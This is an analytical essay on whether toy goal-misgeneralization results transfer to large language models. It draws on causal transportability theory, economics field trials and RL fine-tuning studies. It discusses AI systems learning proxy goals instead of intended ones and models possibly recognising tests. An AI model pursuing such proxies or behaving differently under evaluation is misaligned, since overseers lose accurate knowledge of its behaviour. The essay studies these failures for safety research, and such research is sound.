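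Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, varied who ran a program that funded extra teachers on short-term contracts. Earlier trials in several countries had found that such teachers improve learning at a fairly low cost, and the Kenyan government was planning to hire them nationwide. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group received funding for a contract teacher through World Vision, an international charity, another received it through the government on the same contract terms, and the third got no extra teacher.

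After 17 months, test scores in the charity's group were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the control group. In the government's group they were 0.02 higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

These figures adjust for the schools' scores before the programme, which happened to be higher in the government's group. Without that adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and the tests, found no serious problems, and prefer the adjusted figures. This seems reasonable, but even the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.095, so the evidence that the implementer mattered is only moderate.

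Bold and colleagues suggest that politics and administration explain the gap. The prospect of 18,000 contract teachers led the national teachers' union to demand permanent jobs for them. Teachers who expected a permanent job had less reason to worry about renewal, which may have weakened their incentive to perform well. Teachers in the government's group also waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays improved less.

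This may not have been a failure of external validity. Bo and Galiani define the term to exclude changes to the treatment itself. The written contract was the same in both groups, but if the teachers had different expectations about losing their jobs, they arguably received different treatments. Deaton and Cartwright similarly argue that researchers need evidence that a label such as "contract teacher" identifies the feature that has the effect.

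Minimax-regret training provides a close parallel, because ACCEL worked in Keys and Chests with exact regret but not with estimated regret, which was less reliable. Applying the method to a language model would probably require estimates too, because finding the best possible performance on an open-ended task is much harder than finding the shortest path through a maze. The successful runs with exact regret are therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on a language model.

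### A missing support factor

The Kenyan trial also varied the contract teachers' pay and the training of school management committees, which include parents and oversee the school. The training encouraged them to monitor the teacher's attendance and performance. Averaging the adjusted results over both implementers and both ways of hiring gives the following gains over the control schools, in standard deviations.

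| | Lower pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| Committee not trained | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Committee trained | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Higher pay was associated with a gain that was 0.34 larger where the committee had training and 0.24 smaller where it had none. Bold and colleagues say that committee training "switched on" the benefit of higher pay, which makes training a support factor. If we averaged over the two rows, higher pay would seem to make almost no difference, and we would miss the one combination that worked well.

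These figures are imprecise because each of the two higher-pay groups had only 16 schools, and the fall to −0.09 in particular may be noise. But the practical consequence could have been large, because the government's national programme offered higher pay and left out the committee training, which had been expensive and slow. The programme most resembled the trial variant with central hiring, higher pay and no training, which had the worst results.

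The toy remedies also depend on support factors. Minimax-regret training needs correct rewards in the unusual levels, a reasonably accurate measure of regret and a source of distinguishing levels. Scattering the coins presumably works only if the agent can recognize a coin away from the wall and sometimes reaches one by chance. Before applying either remedy to a language model, we should check whether each condition has a counterpart there. For instance, a model that already solves most problems will earn plenty of reward on distinguishing examples, but the people or programs that grade its answers may misgrade exactly those examples.

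### Where the comparison breaks down

Machine learning researchers can look for support factors far more thoroughly than economists can. Bold and colleagues had between 4 and 12 schools for each of their 16 combinations of implementer, hiring method, pay and training. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, training one agent takes about 40 minutes of GPU time, so training 100 agents for each of 16 combinations would take under 1,100 GPU hours. Machine learning researchers can also train two agents from identical starting weights, one with the intervention and one without, whereas economists can never observe the same school over the same months both with and without the extra teacher.

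This advantage applies only within the settings that researchers have the resources to repeat. A hundred agents trained on one game with different random seeds are more like a hundred pupils in one school than a hundred schools. They show how much results vary by chance in that game, but provide little evidence about how the effect would change with another game or training recipe.

Random sampling, the best remedy for site selection bias, isn't available for the largest models. Allcott recommends choosing sites at random from the population where people will use the result, and he shows that a fairly small random sample predicts the average better than the same number of early adopters. He could show this because he had a list of all 882 large utilities in the United States and data on each. No such list exists for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. A few companies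 build them, each new one may differ from the last in important ways, and the ones we most want to know about don't exist yet.

Even an unbiased average would be of limited use to someone responsible for one model. Differences between sites can cancel out when we generalize from many sites to many others, but generalizing from one site to another requires assuming that the effect is the same in both, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. The effect of Opower's reports ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across the 111 sites, and most of that variation was real, even though the letter was nearly the same everywhere. A toy intervention, by contrast, has to be adapted before anyone can try it on a language model.

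"Scale" also means different things in the two fields. Economists scale up a programme by offering it to more people, and its effect may change because prices move or a union objects. Machine learning researchers scale up by training a larger network on more data, which may change the effect because the network learns different things. The Kenyan result is therefore no particular reason to expect a remedy to fail in a larger model.

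## The formal test for transporting a causal effect

The formal method that Deaton and Cartwright recommend tests whether an experiment in one setting determines the effect in another. Pearl and Bareinboim, who developed it, complain in *External Validity* (2014) that researchers usually just list "threats", meaning ways a result could fail to apply elsewhere. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating the assumptions under which a result does apply invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim want researchers to state those assumptions anyway. A mechanical procedure then produces either a formula for the effect in the new setting or a proof that no formula exists.

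### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable may directly affect the second. In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, a medical trial in Los Angeles, the treatment is $X$, the outcome is $Y$ and the patient's age is $Z$. An arrow goes from $X$ to $Y because the treatment may work, another from $Z$ to $Y$ because age may affect the outcome, and a third from $Z$ to $X$ because older people seek treatment more often. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes and unmeasured background factors determine its value.

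Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, whereas drawing one allows an effect of any size, including none.

The method also depends on the difference between observing who takes a treatment and assigning it. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ among people who happen to take treatment $x$. These people tend to be older, so this number mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of age. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ if researchers gave $x$ to everyone. Age would then no longer influence who gets the treatment, so we delete the arrows into $X$ in the graph and leave every other mechanism unchanged. A randomized trial estimates $P(y \mid do(x))$, and the causal effect is the difference between this probability with the treatment and without it.

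### Selection diagrams and the separation condition

Suppose we want to apply the Los Angeles result in New York, where we can observe people but can't run a trial. We write $P$ for probabilities in the source, Los Angeles, and $P^*$ for probabilities in the target, New York.

To build a selection diagram, we start with the causal graph that the two cities share. For each variable whose mechanism may differ between them, we add a selection node $S$ with an arrow into that variable. If the cities differ only in their residents' ages, the only selection arrow goes from $S$ to $Z$. By leaving out an arrow from $S$ to $Y$, we assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If we drew a selection arrow into every variable, we would not be assuming that the cities share any mechanism, and we could learn nothing about New York from the trial.

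The effect is transportable if, for any mechanisms that fit the diagram, we can compute $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ uniquely from observations and experiments in the source and observations in the target. If two models fit the diagram and match on all of these data but give different effects in the target, the effect isn't transportable.

To show that an effect is transportable, it is enough to find a set of measured variables $Z$ that separates the differences between the settings from the outcome. After deleting the arrows into $X$, we need

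$$Y \perp S \mid Z, X,$$

which means that once we know $Z$ and $X$, learning which setting we are in gives no further information about $Y$. We can check this by looking at every path between $S$ and $Y$, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a middle link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable fixed opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but they become dependent once we learn that at least one came up tails. Adjusting for every available variable can therefore make things worse.

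In the age example, the only path from $S$ to $Y$ runs through $Z$, so holding age fixed blocks it. Because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age, we can then write

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first step splits the target population by age. The second replaces the unknown age-specific results in New York with those from the trial, which the separation condition permits. The resulting transport formula weights each age group's result from the source by how common that group is in the target. Demographers have reweighted results like this for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim add a condition for when doing so is correct.

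### Three standard cases

Pearl and Bareinboim use three versions of the Los Angeles example to show that the right formula depends on where the settings differ.

| What $Z$ is | What differs between the cities | Transport formula for $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How old people are | $\sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$ |
| Language skill, a stand-in for unmeasured age | How language skill depends on age | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
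| A biological marker that the treatment affects | How the marker responds to the treatment | $\sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x)$ |

In the language example, researchers haven't recorded age, but they have recorded language skill, which depends on age and doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire language skills younger. Because the ages match, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would be a mistake even though the scores differ. The effect at a given skill level also differs between the cities, since a New Yorker with a given score is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same score.

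If the skill scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles average may be wrong for New York. Data on treatment, skill and outcome can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include age. Choosing the right formula therefore requires knowing how the difference arose.

In the remaining case, the marker lies between cause and effect. For example, a drug may prevent heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. If cholesterol responds to the drug differently in the target population, we can still use the trial's results for each cholesterol level, but we have to weight them by how common each level is among people in that population who take the drug. Weighting by the cholesterol levels of the whole population would ignore the drug's effect on cholesterol.

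This formula assumes that no hidden variable affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. If one does, researchers can run a second experiment in the target to measure the drug's effect on cholesterol. They still wouldn't need to measure heart disease there, which may take many years to develop.

### An invented example with a proxy goal

In this invented example, researchers make a change to training, $X$, that they hope will stop agents from learning a proxy goal. They apply it in many source tasks and record whether each trained agent pursues the proxy at test, $Y$, and whether the cue for the intended goal is salient (easy to notice), $Z$. With the change, 20% of agents pursue the proxy when the cue is salient and 80% when it isn't. The cue is salient in 25% of source tasks and 75% of target tasks.

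If the settings differ only in how often the cue is salient, the diagram matches the age example. The rates of proxy pursuit with the change are

$$\text{source: } 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.65,$$
$$\text{target: } 0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.35.$$

So a 65% failure rate in the source becomes 35% in the target, even though agents behave the same way in each kind of task.

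To find the effect of the change, we also need the rates without it. Suppose these are 60% with a salient cue and 90% without one. The same calculation gives 82.5% in the source and 67.5% in the target. The change therefore lowers proxy pursuit by 17.5 percentage points in the source and 32.5 in the target. Applying the source effect to the target would underestimate the benefit there, because the change works best in tasks with a salient cue, which are less common in the source.

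These results depend on the diagram as well as the numbers. Suppose human raters decided which cues to label as salient, and the raters in the target applied that label more readily. If the cues are in fact equally easy to notice in both settings, the labels correspond to language skill. The correct rate in the target is then 65%, but reweighting would give 35% and make the change look much safer than it is.

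### When the outcome mechanism differs

These calculations all assume that no selection arrow points into $Y$. If agents in the target may respond differently to a salient cue, an arrow runs directly from $S$ to $Y$, and holding other variables fixed can't block it.

No formula can give the target rate of proxy pursuit if nobody has measured outcomes in the target. If agents there pursued the proxy 20% of the time with a salient cue and 80% without one, the overall rate would be 35%. If those two rates were reversed, it would be 65%, and if every agent pursued the proxy, it would be 100%. All three possibilities fit the source results and the fact that 75% of target cues are salient, so more source experiments would not help.

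If no hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$, observing outcomes in the target can be enough to find the effect there. In the simplest such diagram, $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$, we have $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y \mid x)$, so we can estimate the effect from target data without the source experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim call this effect "trivially transportable".

With a hidden common cause, even unlimited observations in the target may not be enough to determine the effect there. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models that produce the same available data but different effects in the target. We can translate their proof into the invented example, leaving out the salience of the cue. Suppose half of all tasks have a hidden feature, and developers who are free to choose make the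 training change in exactly those tasks. In the source, an agent pursues the proxy if the task has either the feature or the change, but not both.

In the target, every agent pursues the proxy when developers choose freely. One explanation is that the rule is reversed there, so that agents pursue the proxy when the feature and the change are both present or both absent. Another is that agents in the target always pursue the proxy.

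| Rate of proxy pursuit | Rule reversed in target | Always the proxy in target |
|---|---|---|
| Source, developers choose | 0% | 0% |
| Source, change made in every task | 50% | 50% |
| Target, developers choose | 100% | 100% |
| Target, change made in every task | 50% | 100% |

The two models differ only in the last row, which is the quantity we want. Both fit the diagram and all the permitted data, so no formula can compute that quantity from these alone. An experiment in the target would measure it directly, but then we would not need to transport the effect.

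### What completeness means

Larger diagrams are difficult to check by eye, so we can use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain $do$. Depending on the graph, the rules allow us to drop an irrelevant observation, replace an action with an observation, or drop an action that has no effect. An effect is transportable if we can use these rules to rewrite it so that no term contains both $do$ and a selection variable $S$. We can then estimate the terms with $do$ from source experiments and the terms with $S$ from target observations.

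Bareinboim and Pearl turned this search into an algorithm. It splits the effect into pieces and checks whether each piece is the same in the source and the target. If a piece differs, the algorithm tries to compute it from target observations. If that fails, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that prevents the effect from being transported.

The algorithm is provably sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, no other method can compute the effect from the same data and assumptions. A simpler procedure in Pearl and Bareinboim's paper is sound but not complete, so it can fail even when a formula exists.

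Completeness is useful because the obstacle can be far from the outcome. Suppose $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$, a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Z$, and the settings differ in the mechanism for $Z$. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ isn't transportable, even though there is no selection arrow into $Y$. In other cases, a complicated diagram turns out to need few measurements. For one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger examples, the formula is

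$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z) \sum_w P^*(z \mid w) \sum_t P(w \mid do(x), t)\,P^*(t).$$

Researchers would take the two terms with $do$ from the source experiment and the two starred terms on the right from target observations. They could ignore two other variables in the diagram.

When the algorithm fails, we may still be able to transport the effect if we know more than the diagram contains. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their analysis as a worst case because it allows any variable to alter the effect of any other. For example, if we knew that the training change lowers proxy pursuit by the same number of percentage points in every task and both settings, we could apply the source effect in the target even if the overall failure rates differed for unknown reasons.

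The method also extends to several source studies. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, criticises ordinary meta-analysis, which combines studies mainly by taking weighted averages, for "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes taking from each study only the pieces it shares with the target, which can work even when no single study is sufficient. For toy experiments, an average failure rate across several gridworlds is no particular reason to expect the same rate elsewhere, but different gridworlds might supply different parts of a prediction.

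### The graph and the overlap

Every result so far assumes that the diagram is correct. Data can rule out some diagrams, because a diagram implies that certain variables are independent once we hold others fixed. But as the language example shows, two diagrams can fit the same data and require different formulas.

The basic method also assumes that the source and the target share a causal graph. The mechanisms may differ in strength or form, but the variables must be the same and causes must run in the same direction. Whether the coin game and a language model have the same variables is again a question of construct validity.

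The graph also can't contain loops. Deaton and Cartwright point out that this excludes the simultaneous causation of supply, demand and price that economists often study. Tree Gridworld has a similar loop, because the agent's behaviour changes the number of trees, which in turn changes what the agent learns. We can sometimes remove such a loop by giving each variable a separate node for each time step, but this makes the graph much larger.

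Like the adjustment that Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer studied, the formula also needs overlap, meaning that every relevant condition in the target must occur in the source. Otherwise some of the terms $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ are missing. Suppose that in the invented example 40% of target tasks have a salient cue, 20% have a cue that isn't salient, and the other 40% describe the goal only in words, which never happens in the source. The first two groups contribute $0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.24$. The third could contribute anything from 0 to 0.40, so the share of agents that pursue the proxy could be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

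Weak overlap also makes the target estimate imprecise. If only 5 of 500 source tasks had a salient cue and an agent pursued the proxy in one of those 5, the 20% rate would be very uncertain, yet it would get three quarters of the weight in the target estimate. If an agent had pursued the proxy in one more of the 5, the target estimate would be 15 percentage points higher.

Bareinboim and Pearl address overlap between the source and target only through a technical condition that probabilities be positive. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) discusses the related problem of overlap between treated and untreated groups, which he says is prominent in practice but absent from all the discussions of graphs. Researchers can check overlap in measured variables, unlike most of the graph's assumptions, at least if they have data from the target.

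### The dispute over graphs

Deaton and Cartwright, following Muller, object that this method requires the kind of causal knowledge that randomized trials were supposed to make unnecessary. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the two kinds of knowledge are different. Randomization deals with why some people take a treatment and others don't, and researchers may know nothing about that. But they may know a great deal about the differences between populations that his method deals with, partly because they have some control over whom they recruit.

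This reply seems stronger for machine learning than for economics, since researchers who train a network know its architecture, data and reward in detail. But Deaton and Cartwright answer that besides knowing some of the differences, one must also know that the other relevant mechanisms are the same, because each missing selection arrow means that a mechanism is the same in both settings. We can't infer from a list of differences between two training recipes whether the resulting networks respond to a salient cue in the same way.

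Pearl also appeals to completeness. If the analysis shows that an assumption is necessary, other methods need it too, unless they replace it with a different assumption. So nobody can reject the method merely because its assumptions are too strong. Deaton and Cartwright accept the theorems but are more interested in what justifies believing the assumptions, which depends on many kinds of evidence and theory. These positions are compatible, because the theorems establish which assumptions we need, and we have to find out in some other way whether they are true.

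Imbens thinks that finding the graph is the major challenge and that working out what follows from it is much easier. He illustrates this with one of Pearl's examples, a graph of how fumigating soil affects crop yields by killing eelworms. There, birds affect the yield only through the eelworms. Imbens asks why the birds couldn't also eat the seeds, or why fumigation couldn't affect the birds' other food. It is easier to argue for an extra arrow than to convince anyone that an arrow should be missing. He quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's view that anything that could plausibly have an effect will not have an effect of exactly zero.

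If we drew an arrow in a selection diagram for every difference that could matter slightly, almost every variable would have one, and hardly anything would be transportable. A sensible response is to ask how large the differences could be. If the target rates in the invented example are within 5 percentage points of the source rates of 20% and 80%, the overall rate in the target is between 30% and 40%. That range may be precise enough for a decision, even though a selection arrow into $Y$ means the effect isn't formally transportable.

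Imbens says that this kind of sensitivity analysis fits naturally into the potential outcomes framework, which most economists prefer to graphs. The framework defines an effect by comparing what would happen to the same unit with and without a treatment. Imbens also says that the framework handles some common economic assumptions better, such as that a treatment never moves anyone in the wrong direction. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replies that his own approach includes potential outcomes and can express this assumption in the same notation. He sees graphs as an additional tool and thinks it is unreasonable to prefer an approach that rejects tools.

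Imbens thinks causal graphs display assumptions clearly, and he accepts that they help with complicated models of many variables. But he doubts that economists should trust such models, and quotes the economist Jason Abaluck's remark that inference from a graph of 100 variables would be "totally impenetrable". The same worry would apply to a diagram that tried to include every difference between a gridworld agent and a large language model.

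Imbens's other main complaint is that books on causal graphs contain toy models and no substantial empirical examples, so the method can seem to have been developed without real problems to solve. Pearl concedes "much truth" in this, but he blames economists for rejecting graphs from the start and points out that epidemiologists now commonly use them. Their use in epidemiology shows that many scientists find graphs useful, but it doesn't show that transport formulas predict effects accurately.

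A better test is to predict an effect in a new setting and then measure it there. Allcott adjusted for household differences to predict the effects of Opower's energy reports, using the same logic as the transport formula, and his predictions did poorly on such a test. In a selection diagram, differences between utilities would appear as an arrow into the outcome that household data can't block. But Allcott could have used the diagram to foresee the problem only if he had thought to include that arrow before seeing the later results.

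The method's most important limitation is that it moves the difficulty of generalizing into drawing the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than a causal graph of either setting alone, but they reply that any attempt to justify transfer requires this knowledge. That is a good defence, since anyone who transfers a result without a diagram makes the same kind of assumptions without stating them.

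Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. Joshi and colleagues discuss edits that change what a model outputs about some subject but stop working when a user paraphrases the question. They regard such failures as predictable consequences of unexamined transport assumptions. However, they list as an open question whether the formal criteria can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts it will work on.

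## Listing the differences between a game agent and a large language model

To draw a selection diagram for goal misgeneralization, we start with a causal graph of how training produces the failure. The toy results suggest six variables:

- $\alpha$, the share of training examples that are distinguishing
- $C$, cue salience, meaning how much more easily the network detects the cue for the proxy goal than the cue for the intended goal
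- $K$, the concepts and behaviours that the network has before reinforcement learning begins
- $\varepsilon$, the optimization slack, meaning how far below the best possible average reward training may stop
- $G$, the goal that the system learns
- $Y$, its behaviour in the new situation

### Drawing the graph

Scattering some of the coins changed which goal the CoinRun agents learned, so we need an arrow from $\alpha$ to $G$. We also need an arrow from cue salience to $G$, because extra copies of the grid marking the dish made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. Longer training gradually reduced the failure in the same game, so we need an arrow from slack to $G$ as well.

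The diagram needs three arrows from prior concepts and behaviours ($K$). A network that already has a concept will more easily detect the cue for that concept ($K \rightarrow C$). An existing behaviour may survive further training ($K \rightarrow G$), as values from the first stage did in Brown and Young's mazes. Existing abilities limit how competently the system can act in a new situation ($K \rightarrow Y$).

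The learned goal affects behaviour, and $\alpha$ needs a direct arrow to $Y$ as well, since scattered coins may teach an agent to recognize coins away from the wall whatever its goal is. The whole graph is

$$\alpha \rightarrow G,\quad C \rightarrow G,\quad \varepsilon \rightarrow G,\quad K \rightarrow C,\quad K \rightarrow G,\quad K \rightarrow Y,\quad G \rightarrow Y,\quad \alpha \rightarrow Y.$$

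We can't observe $G$ directly, so we have to infer it from $Y$. The random seed also affects $G$. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures from their maze, 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and many had no strong preference. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, so even a perfect diagram would give only the probability that this run fails.

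### Where the mechanisms differ

Large language models differ from game agents in at least six relevant ways, and together these affect every variable in the graph.

| Difference in a large language model | Mechanism it changes | Likely effect on the failure | Did a toy experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining supplies concepts and ready-made behaviours | $K$ | Rarer if the intended goal is a familiar concept | Partly, through an earlier training stage in mazes |
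| Developers can state the goal in words | $C$ | Rarer | Yes, but in very little work |
| Competence precedes reinforcement learning | $G$ | Either way, depending on existing habits | Partly, because agents in a second stage could already navigate |
| Training tasks are many | $\alpha$ | Rarer for proxies that fail in some tasks | No |
| Reward is noisier | $\varepsilon$ | More common | No |
| The model may recognise a test | $Y$ | Harder to detect, and possibly more common | No |

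Because selection arrows point into $G$ and $Y$, no transport formula can predict a language model's failure rate using only game experiments. Pretraining alone would be a serious obstacle, because none of the game agents were pretrained.

We can still ask in which direction each difference would change a toy result, and by how much. If a difference is small, or changes the result in a known direction, the toy result may still support a prediction about the direction of the effect in a large model.

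### Pretrained concepts and salient cues

Some of the clearest evidence about pretraining comes from supervised classification, not reinforcement learning. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences that it could classify either by a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", or by a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". A small share of the training sentences fitted only the grammatical rule, so these examples distinguished it from the superficial one.

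Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched to the grammatical rule when the share was between 0.3% and 1%. Those pretrained on 1 billion words switched when it was between 0.1% and 0.3%. The published model sometimes used the grammatical rule with no such sentences, though it still often used the superficial rule.

Most of the models could detect the grammatical features long before they preferred to use them. So a language model that has the concept of the intended goal may still learn the proxy.

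Pretraining on more text and using a larger network can also have opposite effects. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, added facts about invented creatures to the pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. After learning a new fact about one creature, the models extended it more readily to creatures in the same category than to others. This tendency was stronger in models with more pretraining, but weaker in larger models given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts faster and so rely less on categories. If the same is true of goals, we can't assume that a larger model will need fewer distinguishing examples.

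Cue salience also matters when reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" accompanied the high ratings and served as the proxy cue. To measure how easily GPT-2 could detect each cue, the researchers trained a classifier to find it and calculated how many bits were needed to transmit the classifier and the labels, with fewer bits meaning the cue was easier to detect.

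When the intended cue was easiest to detect, GPT-2 learned without any counterexamples to ignore the proxy cue when that cue appeared alone. In three tasks with progressively harder cues, the share of counterexamples it needed rose from 1% to 5% to 50%. Even after learning to ignore the proxy cue, GPT-2 still often failed in most of the tasks when the intended cue appeared without the proxy, a combination it had never seen in training. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that didn't learn the basic task, and they considered only one proxy at a time.

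Brown and Young offer a way to put cue salience into an equation. They describe an object by a list of features $\phi$, and use a matrix $M$ to represent how quickly the network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal object with features $\phi^{(g)}$, the value it should assign to another object $\phi'$ is

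$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot M M^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert M^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}},$$

where $\tau$ allows for imperfect training. Suppose the network never confuses features, and the matrix entries are 2 for shape and 1 for colour. The learning rates are the squares of these entries, so the network learns to value shape four times as fast as colour. After training on a red cross, it should value a black cross at $4/(4+1) = 80\%$ of a red cross and a red ring at 20%.

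Brown and Young fitted an equation with 57 parameters to the behaviour of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. The equation might also hold for a language model, and it is more likely to transfer than a preference for crosses. However, $M$ would have to be measured again, because its values reflect the image network they used.

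### A goal stated in words

A developer can tell a language model the intended goal, a cue the coin agent never had. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), instructions can change which feature a language model relies on when the examples in its prompt fit more than one, and they work particularly well on models already trained to follow instructions. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models generalized according to the prompt when it implied different categories from those learned in training.

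These experiments didn't continue training the models with a reward that the proxy also satisfies. If every training prompt asks for the correct answer and the correct answer is always option A, a model that ignores the question and chooses A still earns full reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore make the model's behaviour depend less on the instruction. I expect instructions to help most when they vary across training tasks and the model has to follow them to earn reward.

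Little toy-environment research addresses this difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites Starace (2023), who gave agents natural-language task descriptions to try to steer them towards the intended goal.

### Reinforcement learning as a choice among behaviours

A CoinRun agent has to learn how to jump while it learns where to go. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many abilities and habits, so training may mostly change how often it uses each one. Barzdukas and colleagues describe this with a mixture of policies:

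$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, and each $\pi_i$ a fixed way of responding that the model uses with probability $w_i$. Training changes only the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of policy $i$, the mixture earns $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and following the gradient of this reward gives

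$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for the case where the rewards aren't all equal. By the *concentration* result, the probability of every policy that earns less than the best one goes to zero. The *amplification* result covers policies that tie for the best reward $r^*$. If policy $i$ starts out more probable than policy $j$, the ratio between them keeps growing, because

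$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)>0.$$

The less probable policy doesn't necessarily disappear, since the growth slows as worse policies die out and $\bar r$ approaches $r^*$.

If there are no distinguishing examples, the intended policy and the proxy policy earn the same reward. Training then favours whichever was already more common, so the result depends on the model's habits before reinforcement learning. If the proxy loses $L$ on a share $\alpha$ of the examples, and these are the only two policies, then

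$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_{\rm intended}}{w_{\rm proxy}}=2\,w_{\rm intended}\,w_{\rm proxy}\,\alpha L.$$

Any positive share eventually removes the proxy, but halving the share doubles the time required. An intended policy that starts with a probability of 1% also takes about eight times as long to match the proxy's probability as one that starts at 10%. The share needed within a fixed training budget therefore depends on how likely the model is to follow the intended policy at the start.

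The earlier experiment with Alice and Bob shows this kind of selection. Alice answers only questions labelled A, and Bob answers only those labelled B. After fine-tuning on 1,500 transcripts, the small language model Gemma 3 1B answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on label A then made Alice the dominant character. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B.

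According to the equations, accuracy on label A should have roughly doubled along with Alice's probability. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that they measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

Another of their experiments illustrates amplification. They labelled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, for which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The 2026 policy would have generalized further, but the 2025 policy reached 81% because it had started with three times the share.

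Barzdukas and colleagues built these mixtures by hand. Neither Alice nor Bob answers questions under both labels, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of the policy a developer would want. The original Gemma model answered both kinds of question with about 65% accuracy, but fine-tuning suppressed that ability before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows what training selects when the desired policy is missing, but not how often it is missing in an ordinary pretrained model.

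A less artificial test gives the idea partial support. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several formats, then rewarded correct answers. Each model quickly settled on one format, usually the one with which it was most accurate. But one model settled on a less accurate format and its overall accuracy fell, which contradicts concentration. The format also depended on model size. With the same pretraining data, a 150-million-parameter model settled on simple code and a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary language, so extrapolating from the smaller model would have given the wrong format for the larger one.

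These formats are different ways to reach the same answer, so they are only loosely analogous to different goals. Training also improved the solutions within a format, whereas each policy in the equations is fixed.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the desired behaviour is very rare. Models were rewarded only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing. Adding more distinguishing examples may therefore do little if a language model almost never shows the intended behaviour in them. By the same reasoning, the model is unlikely to learn a strange proxy that it never tries.

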